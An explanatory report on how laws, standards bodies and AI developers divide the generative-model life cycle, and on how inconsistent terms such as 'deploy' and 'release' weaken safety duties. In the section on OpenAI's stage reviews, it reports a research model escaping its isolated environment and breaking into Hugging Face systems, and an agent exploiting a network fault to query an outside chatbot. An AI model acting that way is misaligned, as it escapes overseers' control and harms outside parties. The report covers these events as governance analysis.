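# Why the generative AI model life cycle has no shared vocabulary, and what that does to safety governance

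## How a generative model is built, supplied and regulated

A generative AI model is a computer program trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images, sound or code. Its life cycle begins with planning and training, continues through testing, supply to customers and repeated updates, and ends when the developer withdraws it. Since 2024 the European Union and several US states have passed laws that attach safety duties to points in this life cycle. For instance, a company must publish a report before deploying a model, and another before deploying a substantially changed version. These duties depend on what words such as "deploy" mean, but lawmakers, standards bodies and developers use them differently.

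Under SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, the date a company deploys a new model determines when it must publish a transparency report. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions and, for the largest companies, their assessments of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI policy, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Suppose a Californian company lets its own staff use a new language model in February, gives fifty outside firms access in April and opens it to the public in June. Under this definition, it would have deployed the model in April.

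Staff are not a third party on any ordinary reading, so giving them access in February did not require a report. (A large developer must still send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.) The April release is harder to classify, because the definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. If the fifty firms are mainly testing it, the report can wait until June. If they are mainly using it to draft contracts or fix code, the report was due in April and the company is two months late. Many early customers will do some of both. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, penalties run up to $1 million per violation. The dates are invented, but developers do launch models in stages like these.

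### From data to retirement

Long before February, the company gathers text from web pages, books, computer code and licensed archives. It removes duplicates and unwanted material, and software splits the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with random values. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage. A program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens in a first large run that developers call pre-training.

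The size of a run matters in law, and a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate of it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so that

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations. This would slightly exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations in the Californian and New York laws. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the estimate counts only those parameters.

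After pre-training, the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the company trains it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some developers use the term "mid-training" for work that falls between these two stages, and they do not all agree on where each stage begins and ends.

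The company also tests the model for capabilities and dangers, because nobody can determine what it can do by inspecting its parameters. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim assessment by 75 experts, described the capabilities of general-purpose AI as difficult to estimate reliably and methods for explaining a model's outputs as severely limited. Developers start testing before training is finished, trying out intermediate versions and training again when they find a weakness.

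Training produces a file of parameters and some code to run it. To make a product, engineers add a chat window, standing instructions on how the model should behave, filters that block certain requests or answers, and perhaps tools such as web search. The whole product is an AI system, and the trained component is the AI model.

The company can then supply the model through an interface, with customers sending requests to computers that the company or its cloud partner runs. The company keeps the parameters private, can monitor use, and can cut off a customer's access. Alternatively, it can offer the parameters for download. Anyone may then run the model on their own machines and alter it, including its filters, and the company has no practical way to recall the copies.

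Updates follow within weeks or months. Some change the model's parameters, while others change only its standing instructions, a filter or a tool. The product often keeps its name, so a customer may be unable to tell which kind of update it received. Developers retire a model behind an interface by switching the interface off, but retiring a model that people have downloaded means little more than ending support.

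These stages do not happen in a strict order. A developer's staff may use one version while reinforcement learning continues on the next, records of their use may become training data, and a single pre-trained model may go into several products with different launch dates. A regulator who needs a single date for the end of training or the supply of the model therefore has several to choose from.

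### The three laws

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its current scope clause, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the Union market, and providers that place AI systems on that market or put them into service, wherever the provider is based. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes a delay to 2027 and 2028 for many duties on high-risk systems, meaning systems in sensitive uses such as safety equipment. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and does not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

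California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied to developers of frontier models since 1 January 2026. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, which sets out their own rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have imposed duties before training began, but the governor vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that SB 53 concentrates on the deployment stage instead, so much more depends on how "deploy" is defined.

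New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and an extensive amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definition of "deploy" word for word, but it also says that a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This matters for the February date because the Act does not define "operate", and staff use in a Manhattan office could well count. If it does, the company would need its statement in place months before it deployed anything.

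Both state laws stand for now. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that New York had opened its registration portal for large developers and that the attorney general was hiring an enforcement team. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, including all of these, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

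### Who does what

In American usage, the company that trains a model is its developer. Both state laws apply to a "frontier developer", which includes anyone who has only started a training run but intends to pass the threshold. The EU uses the term "provider" for whoever develops a model or system, or commissions one, and places it on the market under its own name. A retailer that commissions a chatbot and sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider of an AI system in the EU, but it is not a developer in the American sense because it has trained nothing.

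A software firm that takes the Californian company's model, trains it further on insurance claims and sells the result is a downstream modifier. Its position under the state laws is less certain than that of the companies before and after it in the supply chain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states that RAISE does not cover companies that merely use, license or host other people's models, or build applications on them. Another law firm's analysis, Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the Act applies to them.

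The cloud business whose computers run the model is the host. An insurer that buys the claims tool and uses it under its own authority is a deployer in EU law, and the clerk who types in the questions is a user. Orrick defines deployers as "users", a convenient shorthand that doesn't distinguish the insurer from the clerk. The state laws give almost no role to either of them. They mention users mainly as people whose control a dangerous model might evade.

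### Three kinds of gap

A definitional gap arises when a duty depends on a term that is undefined, defined in conflicting ways, or defined without a clear boundary.

California requires every transparency report to give the model's release date, and New York has copied the requirement, but neither law defines "release". The company in the example could give either April or June as the date and defend its choice.

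"Deploy" has conflicting legal meanings. In California and New York, a company deploys a model by supplying it to others, whereas in the EU the deployer is the party that uses the system. An insurer that runs a claims tool in its own offices and supplies it to nobody else is therefore a deployer under EU law but deploys nothing under California law. A compliance officer who applies one jurisdiction's definition to the other's rules will assign the duty to the wrong company.

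SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a model, but the law does not define how much change is substantial. Large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they decide. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the report but do not have to publish a framework, so they may have no written test.

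New York has a better chance than California of closing such gaps without a new statute. Cooley notes that New York's regulator has broad power to make rules under the Act, while California's administering agency has no similar power.

### What a thing is, and how to tell

A conceptual definition explains what kind of thing a term refers to, while an operational definition supplies a test for deciding whether a particular case counts. SB 53 builds an operational definition on a conceptual one. It defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Two careful people could disagree about whether a model for weather forecasting or protein design meets that definition. The law then defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Counting operations can settle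 whether a model is a frontier model, once everyone agrees that it is a foundation model.

The count covers later training as well as the original run. If pre-training took 9 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning took another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is over the threshold, although neither run reached it alone.

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and related terms. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The present threshold is simple to apply but harder to verify, because the developer holds the records of its training runs and need not include the compute figure in its transparency report.

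Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system counts as high-risk can depend on whether it is a "safety component" of a product. The European Union conceded in its 2026 amendment that the original wording "does not provide the necessary clarity" for providers to determine this. The amended test is based on the system's intended purpose. A system performs a safety function if the provider means it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it only adds convenience or improves performance. This should be easier to apply, but it also makes the classification depend largely on the provider's own account of its product.

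The threshold of 10^26 operations is a clear test, but it is a proxy for dangerous ability and can miss models that have it. The California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. Distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is an obvious way for that to happen, because the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the compute. New York's original Act covered models that developers distilled from frontier models, but the March amendment removed that clause.

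## How standards bodies and governments divide the AI life cycle

International bodies and governments have published AI life cycles that lawmakers can use to define "training" or "deployment". Most follow a similar order, from planning through data, model-building and testing to use and retirement. But they are meant to help organisations plan work and manage risk, and few of their stages have boundaries clear enough to assign a date to.

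The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2024. The OECD has strongly influenced how other bodies define "model" and "system", and some have also drawn on its life cycle. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted an OECD scheme for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023.

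The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards jointly. Their basic AI vocabulary, *Information technology* (ISO/IEC 22989), sets out a series of stages. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (ISO/IEC 5338, 2023) describes the work done within those stages. India has adopted 5338 unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). The stage names also appear in newer documents, such as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, which uses them to sort testing techniques.

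Some schemes are shorter. A one-page glossary in *AI Governance Day*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), has four stages. The Australian government's *AI system lifecycle* groups its steps under the headings discover, operate and retire. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), a guide written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes the life cycle of a generative model specifically. Version 2.0 dates from January 2025.

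| Framework | Begins with | Stages | Ends with | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (2024) | Planning | Plan and design; collect and process data; build or adapt model; test, evaluate, verify and validate; make available for use or deploy; operate and monitor; retire or decommission | Retirement | System |
| NIST | Planning | Plan and design; collect and process data; build and use model; verify and validate; deploy and use; operate and monitor; use or impacted by | Use and its effects on people | System |
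| ISO/IEC 22989 | Inception | Inception; design and development; verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring; continuous validation; re-evaluation; retirement | Retirement | System |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Inception | No fixed set: takes the 22989 stages as an example and describes 33 processes | Retirement | System |
| Australia, *AI system lifecycle* | Design | Discover (design, data, train, evaluate); operate (integrate, deploy, monitor); retire (decommission) | Retirement | System |
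| ITU | Design | Design; training; enhancement; deployment | Deployment | Model or system |
| Alt and colleagues (BSI) | Planning | Planning; data; development; operation | Operation | Generative model |

### Where the stages differ

Compute thresholds depend on training, yet only the ITU and Australia give training a stage or step of its own. The OECD puts it under building a model, and ISO/IEC 22989 puts it under design and development. The ITU's "enhancement" comes closest to separating later training from earlier training. It covers refinements after training that improve accuracy, efficiency or performance. Reinforcement learning would fit that description, but so would a new filter or faster code. The ITU also describes a trained model as ready for deployment, so enhancement may be optional.

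Alt and colleagues describe two phases of training for language models. The model first gains a general understanding of language from unlabelled text, and fine-tuning then specialises it for particular tasks. Their life cycle omits this division and has a single development phase, which covers choosing the model's architecture and size, training it and validating it.

Their development phase can also begin with choosing a pre-trained model that someone else has built. The software firm that trains the Californian company's model on insurance claims would therefore be in its development phase while the Californian company was already in its operation phase. Because the two life cycles overlap, "development" and "operation" would both be correct answers to a regulator who asks what stage "the model" has reached.

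The guide defines a developer just as broadly, to include anyone who fine-tunes a model or configures one for a particular use by writing instructions for a chatbot. An insurer that wrote such instructions would be a developer under the BSI's definition, but probably only a deployer under the EU's.

In 2024, the OECD partly addressed this problem by expanding its 2019 model-building phase to include adapting an existing model to specific tasks. A software firm that adapts a model now has a place in the life cycle, but it shares that phase with the company that originally trained the model. The phase therefore doesn't help lawmakers who want to give the two companies different duties.

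"Validation" falls at different points in different life cycles. In machine learning it usually means using held-back data to choose between candidate versions of a model, and the BSI guide places it in development. In 5338, validation checks that a system achieves its intended use in the setting where people work with it. An annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards text shows this process after the system has moved into that setting, although 22989 puts its combined verification and validation stage before deployment. A law requiring validation before deployment would match what engineers already do when they choose between candidate models, but it would reverse the order in the annex.

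In 5338, deployment is part of the transition process, which installs a verified system and moves it into "operational status". By this description, the Californian company had deployed its new model by February, when staff were using it for ordinary work. That is two months earlier than under SB 53. The standard's operation process also covers replacing a model more often than the rest of the system, for example after retraining, and treats each replacement as a deployment.

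NIST's deployment stage includes pilots, so it would cover the access that fifty outside firms received in April even if they were mainly testing the model. California's definition would exclude access that was mainly for testing. "Use" also appears in three of NIST's seven headings ("build and use model", "deploy and use" and "use or impacted by"), so the framework has no single point at which use begins. The OECD's phrase, "make available for use/deploy", fits February, April and June equally well.

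The schemes also end at different stages. The ITU calls deployment the final stage, so no stage covers monitoring, updates or withdrawal. The BSI's operation phase includes adjustments to the model after training, but no retirement phase follows it. NIST has no retirement stage either, though elsewhere in its framework it asks organisations to have procedures for decommissioning systems safely. The disposal process in ISO/IEC 5338 also covers data, because old data can carry privacy and security risks. A separate standard for the data life cycle, ISO/IEC 8183 (2023), has two final stages, decommissioning the data and then decommissioning the system.

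### What ISO/IEC 5338 inherits from software engineering

Most of 5338 comes from two older engineering standards, 12207 on software and 15288 on systems in general. Together they define thirty processes, such as defining requirements, verification and maintenance. The newer standard keeps all thirty and adds three: knowledge acquisition, data engineering and continuous validation. Some of the inherited processes, including integration, are unchanged, while others gain notes on AI. According to the note on verification, engineers have to check a model statistically because it only approximates the behaviour they want.

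Extending 12207 is practical because most of an AI product is ordinary code and databases, and an engineering department that already follows the standard can keep its procedures and add to them. The additions address real differences between AI and other software. Continuous validation, for example, exists because a model can become less accurate without anybody changing it. If house prices move, a model trained on last year's sales will keep predicting last year's prices.

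The approach works less well for general-purpose models, and the first problem is setting requirements. In 5338, a project sets requirements for a model, builds it and then verifies that it meets them. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a model that can tell a cat from a dog in 90% of daytime photographs showing the whole animal. That is a sensible target for a classifier, but a large language model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer never considered. Checking it against a specification would miss any dangerous ability that nobody thought to include. The standard recommends monitoring for unexpected behaviour after deployment, by which time dangerous behaviour could already have caused harm.

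Later training is also hard to classify. ISO/IEC 5338 assigns training to the implementation process and retraining to either implementation or maintenance. It lists changes in operations, changes in the data, falling precision and the passage of time as reasons to update a model. Developers of generative models have other reasons, such as adding a skill or teaching the model to refuse certain requests. Under the standard, the software firm's work on insurance claims could be maintenance, which would mean the firm is looking after somebody else's system, or implementation, which would mean it is building a new one.

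The closest match for the firm's work is transfer learning, in which engineers adapt an existing model for "a slightly different use case". But turning a general language model into an insurance claims tool is more than a slight change. The standard uses "model tuning" to mean searching for the best hyperparameters, which are settings that control how training runs, such as the size of each adjustment. Fine-tuning usually means further training that changes the model's parameters, so a reader who equates the two terms will misread the standard.

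Under ISO/IEC 5338, separate organisations can own any subset of the life cycle stages, and the acquisition and supply processes cover what passes between them. Both processes rely on an agreement in which a customer states requirements and a supplier meets them. But a firm that downloads an open-weight model states no requirements, and the developer may never learn that the firm exists. The standard's maintenance process also recommends going back to an earlier version when a model performs badly, which a developer cannot do for downloaded copies.

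In the annex, the drafters compared the older processes with cases from an earlier ISO/IEC collection, including systems that find defects in wind turbine blades, predict eyesight after laser surgery and control traffic signals. They found examples of training, evaluation and retraining, but none of validation or of the transition process, which covers deployment. Deployment, the event on which California's transparency reports depend, is therefore among the parts of the standard least supported by practical examples.

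It would be unfair to judge ISO/IEC 5338 as a source of legal triggers, because it was not written to be one. The standard "does not prescribe a specific life cycle", and its stages can overlap or repeat. A project can leave out an irrelevant process if it records the reason. Stages can also have entry and exit criteria suited to the system, so a developer could specify exactly which saved version of a model marks the end of pre-training. Another developer could choose a quite different marker and conform equally well, which would leave an auditor unable to compare the two.

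### The draft amendment on generative AI

The committee responsible for 22989 began updating it for generative AI in October 2023, when it registered ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1*. National bodies started voting on a full draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), in August 2025. The draft contains 17 new definitions and explanatory text.

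Six of the defined terms are general. An AI model is a "model used in an AI system", which taken literally would exclude a trained model that nobody has yet put into a system. Generative AI is defined as a field of research and development, and its products are defined separately as generative AI systems, which aim to produce new content. A retrieval-augmented generation system also looks up existing data, such as a company's documents, to inform what it produces. A token is a unit of content that a model "treats as semantically meaningful", which is an odd description because language models often process word fragments. The sixth term, probability distribution, comes from another ISO standard.

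"Foundation model" matters more, because the Californian and New York laws both depend on the term. The draft defines it as an AI model suitable for, or readily adaptable to, a wide range of tasks "in one or more domains". California's law also requires that the model be trained on broad data and designed for general output. The draft mentions training on a large amount of data only in a note, as a typical way to build such a model. It is unclear whether a model that does many different jobs within protein design would count as a foundation model in California, but it probably would under the draft.

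The draft defines a large language model as one that encodes the functioning of natural language "with a large number of parameters". It gives no figure, so the term could not serve as a threshold. The draft also defines three related terms that describe how such models work. Attention weights the parts of an input by importance, and self-attention does so by comparing those parts with one another. Self-supervised machine learning trains a model on unlabelled data by using labels that the data already contain, as next-token prediction does.

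Another five entries describe neural network designs: the generative adversarial network, the variational autoencoder, the diffusion model and two senses of "transformer". One sense covers any network that uses self-attention to model relationships in a sequence, while the other covers only networks with both an encoder and a decoder.

The last entry defines "prompt" as an input that provides "overarching instructions on how to process the input". This fits a developer's standing instructions better than it fits a customer's question. The draft distinguishes a system prompt from a user prompt elsewhere, but defines neither.

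All 17 entries name things, techniques or fields of work. None names an event in a model's life, which is where safety duties start. Neither pre-training nor fine-tuning has an entry, although the note on foundation models comes close to describing pre-training. Fine-tuning comes up in an explanatory passage on retrieval, which presents retrieval as a way to give a model new data "without the need to fine tune or retrain" it and refers the reader to subclause 5.24. That subclause is in the part of the standard that explains concepts, so anything it adds about fine-tuning doesn't count as a definition.

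The new definitions also omit deployment and release. Deployment remains the name of a stage in the 2022 text, but release is not a stage. The draft adds a few lines on alignment, the effort to make the use and outcomes of AI systems match human values and expectations. They describe safety alignment as putting safeguards in the system and its use, which could mean training, filters or terms of service.

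The draft's wording may still change. Voting closed on 17 November 2025, and the European listing gives 17 March 2027 as the publication date. That would be almost three and a half years after registration, partly because national bodies vote more than once. Any remaining gaps could have legal effects because, according to the draft's cover page, national regulations may one day refer to the standard.

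A parallel amendment on generative AI will update ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for systems that use machine learning. The five-page draft, ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025), has the same voting deadline and listed publication date as the 22989 draft. The two are meant to work together, and the 22989 draft refers readers to 23053 for more on self-supervised learning and generative adversarial networks.

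Each standard also has a second amendment on the way. The committee registered ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* on 26 October 2025. The next day it registered ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 2*, for which a working group has since prepared a draft. The public entries give no subject for either amendment. Both are too early in development for a regulator writing rules in 2027 to count on them.

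### Security standards in Europe and China

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) divides the life cycle by security task. Its standard for securing AI models and systems, EN 304 223, groups 13 principles under secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Training falls under development, with no separate phases for pre-training and fine-tuning. Developers must treat a major update to a system as a new version of the model and test its security again, but they have to judge for themselves what counts as major, as they do with substantial modifications in California.

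China has gone further in dividing up training. GB/T 45652-2025, a recommended national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets security requirements for the data used to train generative models, both in pre-training and in what the Chinese text calls optimisation training ("fine-tuning" in the English title). A developer applying the standard has to sort its training data into these two groups, and mid-training data would have to go into one or the other. But because the standard is about data, a company could sort all of it correctly without settling when pre-training ended or when the finished model went into use.

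## How developers and industry groups divide the life cycle

Developers and industry groups divide up the life cycle because developers have to decide who tests a model, when to repeat the tests and which results should halt work. Two industry bodies, the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, have tried to supply common terms, and individual companies publish safety frameworks with their own terms.

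### The Partnership on AI's stages and roles

The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and civil society groups, published *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in October 2023. Using the guidance, a company that provides a model picks the type of model and the type of release, says whether this is an update, and receives a list of recommended practices. The list runs from research and development through pre-deployment to post-deployment.

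The guidance has no separate stage for training. It puts scanning for new risks under research and development and safety testing under pre-deployment, so a developer that tests intermediate versions during training is in both stages at once. It also counts "closed development", in which only staff and a few outside testers have access, as a type of release, so by its definition the Californian company had released its model in February.

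The guidance calls a model "frontier" if it significantly advances on the current state of the art. If a company matched the leading model a year later, its model would therefore count as an ordinary general-purpose model and be subject to lighter recommendations. California's compute threshold would treat the two models alike.

The guidance is more concrete about updates than California's law. It gives adding video to a text-only model and connecting a model to live databases as examples of significant updates. Connecting a model to databases can leave every parameter unchanged, so an update's significance evidently depends on what the product can do. But the guidance only encourages providers to renew their checks, and words such as "drastically" leave the decision to them.

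The 2023 guidance addressed only model providers. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, followed an April 2024 workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub and extended the Partnership's work to the companies that come after the provider. Model adapters fine-tune an open model or otherwise fit it to a purpose, hosting services make models available to others, and application developers build them into products. If the Californian company's model were open-weight, the software firm would be an adapter while it trained the model on insurance claims and an application developer once it built the claims tool.

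These roles don't match the legal ones very well. "Adapter" is broader than "downstream modifier" because it also covers businesses that sell fine-tuning services and may never change a model on their own behalf. A hosting service can be a website that stores a model's files but never runs the model, while cloud businesses that rent out computers have a separate role.

Srikumar and colleagues wanted to show where each company could reduce harm, using the example of sexual imagery made without the subject's consent. The provider can screen its training data, the provider and adapter can filter outputs, the host can moderate the models it carries, and the application developer can detect abuse and take user reports. They also warn that the chain is not linear. Fine-tuning may be skipped, and some work happens in parallel or more than once, so rules may have to consider when a company acts as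 well as what kind of company it is.

A customer sees a much shorter life cycle. An insurer that rents a model through a cloud service chooses the model, connects it to its own data and tests the result. Pre-training ended before the insurer's project began. The insurer may repeat all three steps when the provider withdraws the model.

### The Frontier Model Forum's terms for tests and incidents

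The Frontier Model Forum is a trade body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wrote its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* because developers' evaluations differed in method, purpose and terminology.

The taxonomy separates tests of what a model can do from tests of how well its safeguards work. A maximal capability evaluation looks for the upper limit of a dangerous ability by fine-tuning the model, prompting it carefully and giving it tools. Developers usually run it after they have trained the model to follow instructions and before they add safeguards. A safeguard evaluation comes afterwards, and the Forum recommends repeating it when the training data mix or the safeguards change, when the developer fine-tunes the model further or adds a tool, and when somebody builds the model into a larger system.

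A third type, the uplift study, measures how a model changes what people can do. In the Forum's example, one group attempts steps in making a pathogen with help from a model, and another attempts them with only web search. The difference in their success indicates how much risk the model adds.

This timing assumes that developers add safeguards late and all at once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company now applies its main alignment techniques across more stages of reinforcement learning. A model trained that way may never exist in a finished form without safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows for this by having the company test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which it may have to make specially. In that case, the model "before safeguards" is a test copy that doesn't correspond to any date in the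 training schedule.

The Forum lists the events that should prompt a new safeguard evaluation, but it doesn't specify who should run the evaluation when another company handles the integration. It also uses "deployment" and "release" interchangeably and defines neither.

Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes three more terms that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

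The Forum wants the law to define a reportable incident precisely, because companies will otherwise interpret vague criteria differently and nobody will be able to compare their reports. It offers no definition itself. It also wants the reporting of near misses to be voluntary, arguing that serious incidents could be overlooked among many minor reports. That concern is reasonable, although the Forum's members are among the companies that would have to file the reports.

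### When safety frameworks require an assessment

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve developers' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve cover when or how often the developer will evaluate its models. Developers often revise these frameworks. The wording below dates from December 2025, when Anthropic's was at version 2.2, Google DeepMind's at 3.0 and OpenAI's at 2.

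| Developer | Trigger words | When it applies | Test supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "notably more capable" | At any point, for new and existing models | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements |
| Google DeepMind | "first external deployment" | Before outside use | None |
| Google DeepMind | "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | After an update | Capability evaluations, with no figure |
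| OpenAI | "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" | Before a new or updated deployment | Examples, including every frontier model meant for external deployment |
| OpenAI | "appropriate checkpoint" | During development, if the risk could be severe | None; OpenAI selects it |
| OpenAI | "significant change in the deployment conditions" | After launch | Examples, including release of the weights |
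| Amazon | "major updates" | After launch | Could "meaningfully enhance" capabilities |
| Naver | "increased six times" | Between quarterly evaluations | Performance, with compute as an indicator |

Anthropic's trigger is the most exact. Effective compute adjusts training compute for better methods, so a run that uses twice as many operations as the last fully assessed model, with methods twice as efficient, has four times its effective compute. Improvements from fine-tuning are harder to measure, and Anthropic counts them in calendar time because it has no better metric. If a model is below both limits, Anthropic requires no further testing unless its Responsible Scaling Officer asks for it. Nobody has to establish when training ended, but an outsider could not check the effective compute without the company's records.

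Google DeepMind instead relies on an event, the "first external deployment." Giving fifty outside firms access in April would count as one on any ordinary reading, even if the firms were mainly testing the model. California's definition would exclude access given mainly for testing.

The two companies also differ on when a model needs a new assessment. For OpenAI, enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights can require one even if the model itself is unchanged. Google DeepMind reassesses later versions based on changes in the model's abilities, so releasing the weights of an unchanged model would not clearly require a new assessment. It continues these assessments until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one.

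None of the passages that METR quotes requires an assessment before pre-training begins. Anthropic's rule comes closest, but it takes effect once pre-training is under way. If one of Anthropic's models needs stronger security that is not yet in place, the company compares any model in pre-training with that model and pauses training if the new one is as capable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues for doing risk management work before the final training run, partly because this reduces the burden later.

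OpenAI is adding checks later in training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before "continuing" any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still writing its framework for this at the time. In August it had put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs.

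OpenAI also times its safeguards by how dangerous a model is. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", whether or not the company plans to deploy it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach Critical, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step guidance. For a model like this, safeguards that began only at deployment would come after the most dangerous period.

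### OpenAI's stage reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it enters the next stage (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). OpenAI tightened its requirements after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

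The boundary between research and internal deployment depends on where the model runs. Staff may use a model during the research stage as long as it stays in an isolated environment. Internal deployment begins when they use it outside that environment for everyday work, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Under this rule, the Californian company would have needed a review before February.

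For that review, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Some tests replay records of earlier work by Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The next review, before external deployment, adds more safety evaluations and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders. OpenAI also examines alerts from when staff were using the model, so internal deployment serves partly as a trial for the public launch.

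External deployment means broad supply to individuals and organisations. Fifty firms is not obviously broad, so April remains a borderline case here too.

Safety problems can arise before the first review. In September, an agent working on a training task exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The model was still in research, so no duty tied to deployment would have applied. Whether the episode counted as a reportable incident or a near miss would depend on the definition that the Frontier Model Forum wants legislators to write.

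Several developers have an equivalent of OpenAI's second review. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for its first external deployment, Amazon evaluates new frontier models "prior to deployment", and the coding company Magic promises to run tests before publicly deploying a model that exceeds the current frontier of coding performance.

The first review has fewer counterparts. Amazon's wording could include staff use because it does not specify external deployment. Anthropic's capability test might come due before staff start using a model, but staff use would not trigger it. OpenAI's 2025 framework already covered "significant agents deployed only internally" if they represented a substantial advance in capability, but it did not define "significant" or "substantial". California's law may lead other companies to review models before internal use, because it requires large developers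 to explain how they review risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally".

### What holds a company to its own definitions

Developers' frameworks answer some questions that the formal standards leave open. Anthropic and Naver specify numerically how much change calls for another assessment. OpenAI distinguishes use by its own staff from supply to outsiders, while ISO/IEC 5338 treats both as a single transition into operation. The boundaries between stages of training remain vague. Google DeepMind may evaluate a model when a pre-training or post-training run is complete, but the quoted wording of its framework includes no criterion for completion.

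A company writes these definitions itself and may then be legally required to follow them. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to proceed with developing, supplying or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Developers can still largely decide what their frameworks cover.

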